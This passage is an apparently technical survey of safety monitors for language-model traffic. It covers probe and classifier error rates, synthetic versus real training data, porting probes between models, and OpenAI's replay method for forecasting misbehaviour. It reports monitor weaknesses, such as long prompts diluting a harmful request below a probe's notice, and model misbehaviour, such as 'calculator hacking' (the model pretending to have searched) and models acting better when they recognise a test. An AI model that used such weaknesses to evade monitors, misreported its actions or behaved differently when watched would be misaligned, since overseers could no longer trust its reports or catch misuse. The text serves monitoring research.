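One remedy is to let the probe decide the clear cases and send the uncertain ones to a language model. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of error were wide. Suppose, for example, that a probe sends 95% of harmful messages and 10% of harmless ones to the language model, which then flags 95% of the harmful messages it receives and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Together they catch 90% of harmful messages, as before, but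 the false alarm rate is 0.05% and precision rises from 0.9% to 15%.

### What the flag rate measures

If harm is known to be rare, a team can measure the false alarm rate without any labels. Let p be the share of messages that are harmful, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. The share of traffic the monitor flags is

pc + (1 − p)f = f + p(c − f)

Since c − f is always between −1 and 1, the flag rate is always within p of the false alarm rate. In the example, p is 0.01% and the flag rate is 1.009%. It would be 1.000% if the probe caught no harmful messages and 1.010% if it caught every one. The team needs another source, such as a labelled random sample of the traffic, to learn that harm is this rare.

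By the same arithmetic, the flag rate is useless for measuring the catch rate. If the catch rate fell from 90% to zero, the flag rate would fall by only 0.009 percentage points, and a tiny rise in the false alarm rate would cancel that drop. People who want to get past a monitor also adapt to it, so it may catch a smaller share of their attempts than of examples collected beforehand.

The flag rate does set upper limits on precision and catch rate. If a share p of the traffic is harmful and a monitor flags a share q, its precision is at most p/q and its catch rate is at most q/p. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with weapons of mass destruction. During development they set thresholds with the aim of flagging 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They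 then ran the finished system in the background on real traffic, where it flagged 0.05%. If one conversation in 10,000 was harmful, at most 20% of the flagged conversations were harmful, and the false alarm rate was between 0.04% and 0.05%. If one in 1,000 was harmful, the system caught at most half of the harmful conversations.

By the 3/n rule, a test split needs 6,000 harmless examples, none of them flagged, to show that a classifier's false alarm rate is below 0.05%. A busy service can collect that many unlabelled conversations very quickly.

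A low flag rate across all traffic can hide a high rate on one slice. The previous version of Anthropic's system flagged 0.38% of traffic, but *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes it, reports false alarm rates of 1.50% on one set of chemistry questions and 26.05% on a harder set. If questions like the harder ones made up 0.1% of traffic, they would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall rate, but a chemist who asked them would see about a quarter flagged. Larger classifiers generally did better on these questions. A team can calculate the flag rate on its own chemistry traffic, but harm may be more common there, which would make the flag rate a less accurate measure of false alarms.

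### Probes for Gemini on longer inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with a cyberattack. Most of the attack examples came from security experts. Attacks made up 1,969 of the 3,175 training examples, or 62%.

The researchers deliberately made their splits different from each other. The harmless training prompts came from one Google service, and the harmless validation and test prompts came from another. From the second service, they used only non-coding prompts for validation and only coding prompts for testing. Only the test split included very long prompts, which the researchers made by adding whole codebases to short requests. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

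The table shows how several probes did at the thresholds chosen on the validation split.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Highest scores only | 8.4% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
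| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, with long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

The two averaging probes missed nearly all of the long attacks because averaging over a very long prompt dilutes a short harmful request. Using only the highest scores avoids this, but a longer prompt gives the probe more chances to score harmless text too highly. Using the highest average over any ten-token window reduced both problems. Adding long prompts to the training split also worked, but training then cost 22 times as much.

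Unlabelled traffic would not have revealed that the weighted-average probe missed 88% of the attacks. The probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, so a team that monitored its flag rate on long inputs would have correctly concluded only that it raised few false alarms.

The researchers set the thresholds by counting one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts as much as ten points of missed attacks. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, this treats a missed attack as about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. An earlier weighting gave missed attacks a fifth as much weight. Under that weighting, the probe with ten-token windows flagged 0.2% of ordinary short prompts instead of 0.7%, but it missed 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%. A catch rate from a test split therefore means little without the false alarm rate at the same threshold.

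They also trained each type of probe with 100 random seeds and kept the one with the best validation score. Another seed often did much better on the test split, and they suggested that a better mix of validation data might have helped them choose a better seed. The validation split contained no long prompts, so its scores did not reflect how well a seed handled them.

### How much synthetic data a probe needs

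A synthetic training split can cover only the kinds of conversation its makers thought of. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how much this matters for three tasks: recognising high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instructions. Four language models wrote the training conversations. Checkervarty trained probes on 10 to 590 of them and tested the probes on 14 held-out datasets, each a different kind of conversation. For the high-stakes task, these included medical transcripts and records of an AI using software tools.

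The half-gain size in the table is the number of training examples a probe needs to reach half of its maximum improvement. The last two columns give the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance, for probes trained on one kind of conversation and tested on the other kinds.

| Task | Median half-gain size | Score on other kinds, synthetic conversations | Score on other kinds, real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
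| High-stakes situations | 22 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Harmful replies | 22 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Following instructions | 164 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

When the training and test conversations were of the same kind, the three tasks needed similar amounts of data, with half-gain sizes of 7 to 11 synthetic examples. The tasks differed in how much training on one kind of conversation helped with another. For example, a reply can fail to follow instructions by refusing for no good reason or by repeating an old answer after the user has supplied a new document, and learning to spot the first failure helps little with the second. Checkervarty estimated that this lack of transfer explained 79% of the gap in half-gain size between the instruction task and the other two on synthetic data, and 66% on real data.

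Transfer was worse on real conversations in all three tasks, so checking a probe with only synthetic data makes it look more general than it is. Probes trained on real examples of a given kind scored 0.99 to 1.00 on that kind, while those trained on synthetic examples of it levelled off between 0.84 and 0.96 as examples were added.

Checkervarty suggests listing the K kinds of conversation that the monitor should cover, generating examples of each, and measuring the average transfer score T between kinds. Compared with a single kind, the full set then needs roughly

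1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples. For six kinds and a transfer score of 0.80, this gives three times as many, while the measured figure for the instruction task was about five. The formula came within a factor of two on 12 of the 14 datasets with real examples, and on eight of 13 with synthetic ones.

Listing the kinds of conversation also improved the synthetic data. When the prompt described the kinds in the test data, scores on the instruction task rose by 0.14 to 0.18 for three of the four language models that wrote the examples. Checkervarty could write those descriptions because he knew how the test datasets had been built. A team with a monitor in use would have to find the kinds by reading its unlabelled pool, and would miss any that weren't in it.

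### Synthetic and deployment data for a cyber-misuse probe

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared synthetic and real data directly in a much larger study, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They trained a probe on Reflection AI's language model Beam, using 52,387 conversations. Just over half came from deployment. About a third were synthetic, with a language model playing a user who had a harmful or harmless goal. The rest came from two outside vendors, Gray Swan and Handshake. Another language model divided every conversation into passages and labelled them as harmful or safe.

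They set one threshold to flag at most 1% of harmless validation conversations, and another to flag at most 5%. With the 1% threshold, the probe flagged 0.98% of harmless conversations in the whole test split and caught 80.2% of harmful ones, but the results differed widely between sources.

| Source of test conversations | Harmful caught, 1% threshold | Harmless flagged, 1% threshold | Harmful caught, 5% threshold | Harmless flagged, 5% threshold |
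|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 92.1% | 0.21% | 97.8% | 2.48% |
| Deployment | 72.7% | 1.32% | 92.5% | 6.93% |
| Gray Swan | 77.0% | 1.75% | 89.8% | 19.30% |
| Handshake | 93.2% | 3.61% | 98.1% | 9.64% |

The probe missed more than three times as many harmful conversations on the deployment data as on the synthetic data, and its false alarm rate was six times as high. Testing only on synthetic conversations would have underestimated both kinds of error. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, the deployment figures at the 1% threshold would give a precision of about 0.5%.

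Even the deployment data cannot be an ordinary sample of traffic, because about 45% of its test conversations contained something harmful. On a separate set of 3,217 harmless coding sessions with real users, the 1% threshold flagged 0.09%. The false alarm rate at the same threshold differed about fifteenfold between the two datasets. Where harm is rare, a team can estimate the false alarm rate on its own traffic from the flag rate.

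To measure the value of real examples, Alfano and colleagues trained one probe on synthetic conversations alone and another on a similar amount of data from all three sources. They scored both by the area under the curve for false alarm rates up to 10%, scaled so that chance is 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Including deployment and vendor data raised the score on those sources from 0.698 to 0.836 and lowered the score on synthetic conversations slightly, from 0.937 to 0.930.

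Tests of shifts within the synthetic data had given little sign of this weakness. In some synthetic conversations the AI's software tools really ran, and in others a language model made up their output. Training on conversations with made-up output and testing on those with real output lowered the score by only 0.012. Training on off-policy data, meaning conversations generated by a different language model, also lowered it slightly. A probe trained on DeepSeek V4.1's conversations scored 0.897 on Beam's, while a probe trained on Beam's own scored 0.926. Both losses are much smaller than the 0.138 that the probe gained on deployment and vendor data once its training included such data.

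Alfano and colleagues' probe was still improving when its training data reached a million labelled passages, whereas Checkervarty's probes for two of the three tasks came close to their best performance with 80 examples. The studies used different measures and tasks. Alfano and colleagues scored their probe only at low false alarm rates and required it to find the harmful passage within a long conversation, which is probably harder than classifying a short conversation as a whole.

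The same language model labelled all three splits, so comparing them cannot reveal its labelling mistakes. The researchers read passages that the probe had flagged but the model had labelled safe, from conversations that also contained harmful passages, and many appeared to be harmful. Some of the measured false alarms were therefore probably label errors, but the researchers did not change the labels or the scores.

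### Moving a probe to a new language model

A probe depends on the activations of one language model, so it stops working when the company replaces that model, even if the traffic stays the same. Collecting new labelled activations for every model takes a lot of resources. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) describes each input by how close its activations are to those of a few hundred fixed example texts. These coordinates are comparable across language models, so a probe trained on one model can run on another. The new model only has to process the example texts once, without labels.

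On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their area under the curve above chance, but the score fell from 0.95 to 0.86 on one set of safety data and from 0.89 to 0.73 on one set of trivia questions. Transfer sometimes failed even when a probe trained on the new model's own activations did well. The unlabelled pass over the example texts does not detect these failures, so a team still needs some labelled conversations from the new model to check the probe.

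### Replaying real conversations

Developers also need to know how often a new language model will misbehave, and ordinary tests of this have the same weakness as synthetic splits. Their prompts are often artificial, or come from a selection of difficult cases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method at OpenAI that uses real traffic for the test inputs:

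1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model, after removing identifying details. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have a language model grade each reply for every known kind of misbehaviour, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
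5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates with the forecasts.

The researchers applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5 series releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They compared it with OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. Like the chat team's test split of reported messages, these tests contain a much higher share of difficult cases than ordinary traffic does. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and both methods gave a forecast. The replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, and the usual tests did so in seven.

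Forecasts of the rates were less reliable. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well overall as replaying, mainly because many rates hardly changed. Replaying was closer in eight of the 11 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The largest miss was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

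To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This kept the model and the mix of conversations the same, so any difference from its real rates had to come from the simulation. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation, partly because its tools behaved differently from the real ones, and less from the shift between old and new conversations. Without the simulation's errors, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

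A language model may behave better if it recognises a test, so Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether conversations came from real use or from an evaluation. GPT-5.2 worked like a domain classifier here, though they had not trained it as one. It labelled as evaluations 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones, and 99% to 100% of those from traditional tests.

For AI agents, the simulation also has to supply realistic responses from files, websites and other tools. The researchers had a language model invent these responses in simulations of coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, another model shown a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, after they gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and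 read-only access to online services.

Outside researchers can use public conversations in place of private traffic. Forecasts based on WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, significantly better than chance.

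The method assumes its graders' judgments are correct. A grader that wrongly flags one reply in 10,000 would by itself produce a rate of ten per 100,000, several times the forecast for calculator hacking. Because the same grader is used for the forecast and the later measurement, the two can agree closely while both are wrong. For deceptive behaviour, the graders also rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not always reveal its intentions.

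The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the forecasts apply best to the remaining traffic. Each simulation also stops after one reply, so it cannot show how a user would respond to the new model. Usage can change too, especially when the new model has new abilities that nobody has yet asked it to use.

Like any random sample, the replayed conversations will probably miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, but that would still miss failures that only a new kind of request can trigger.
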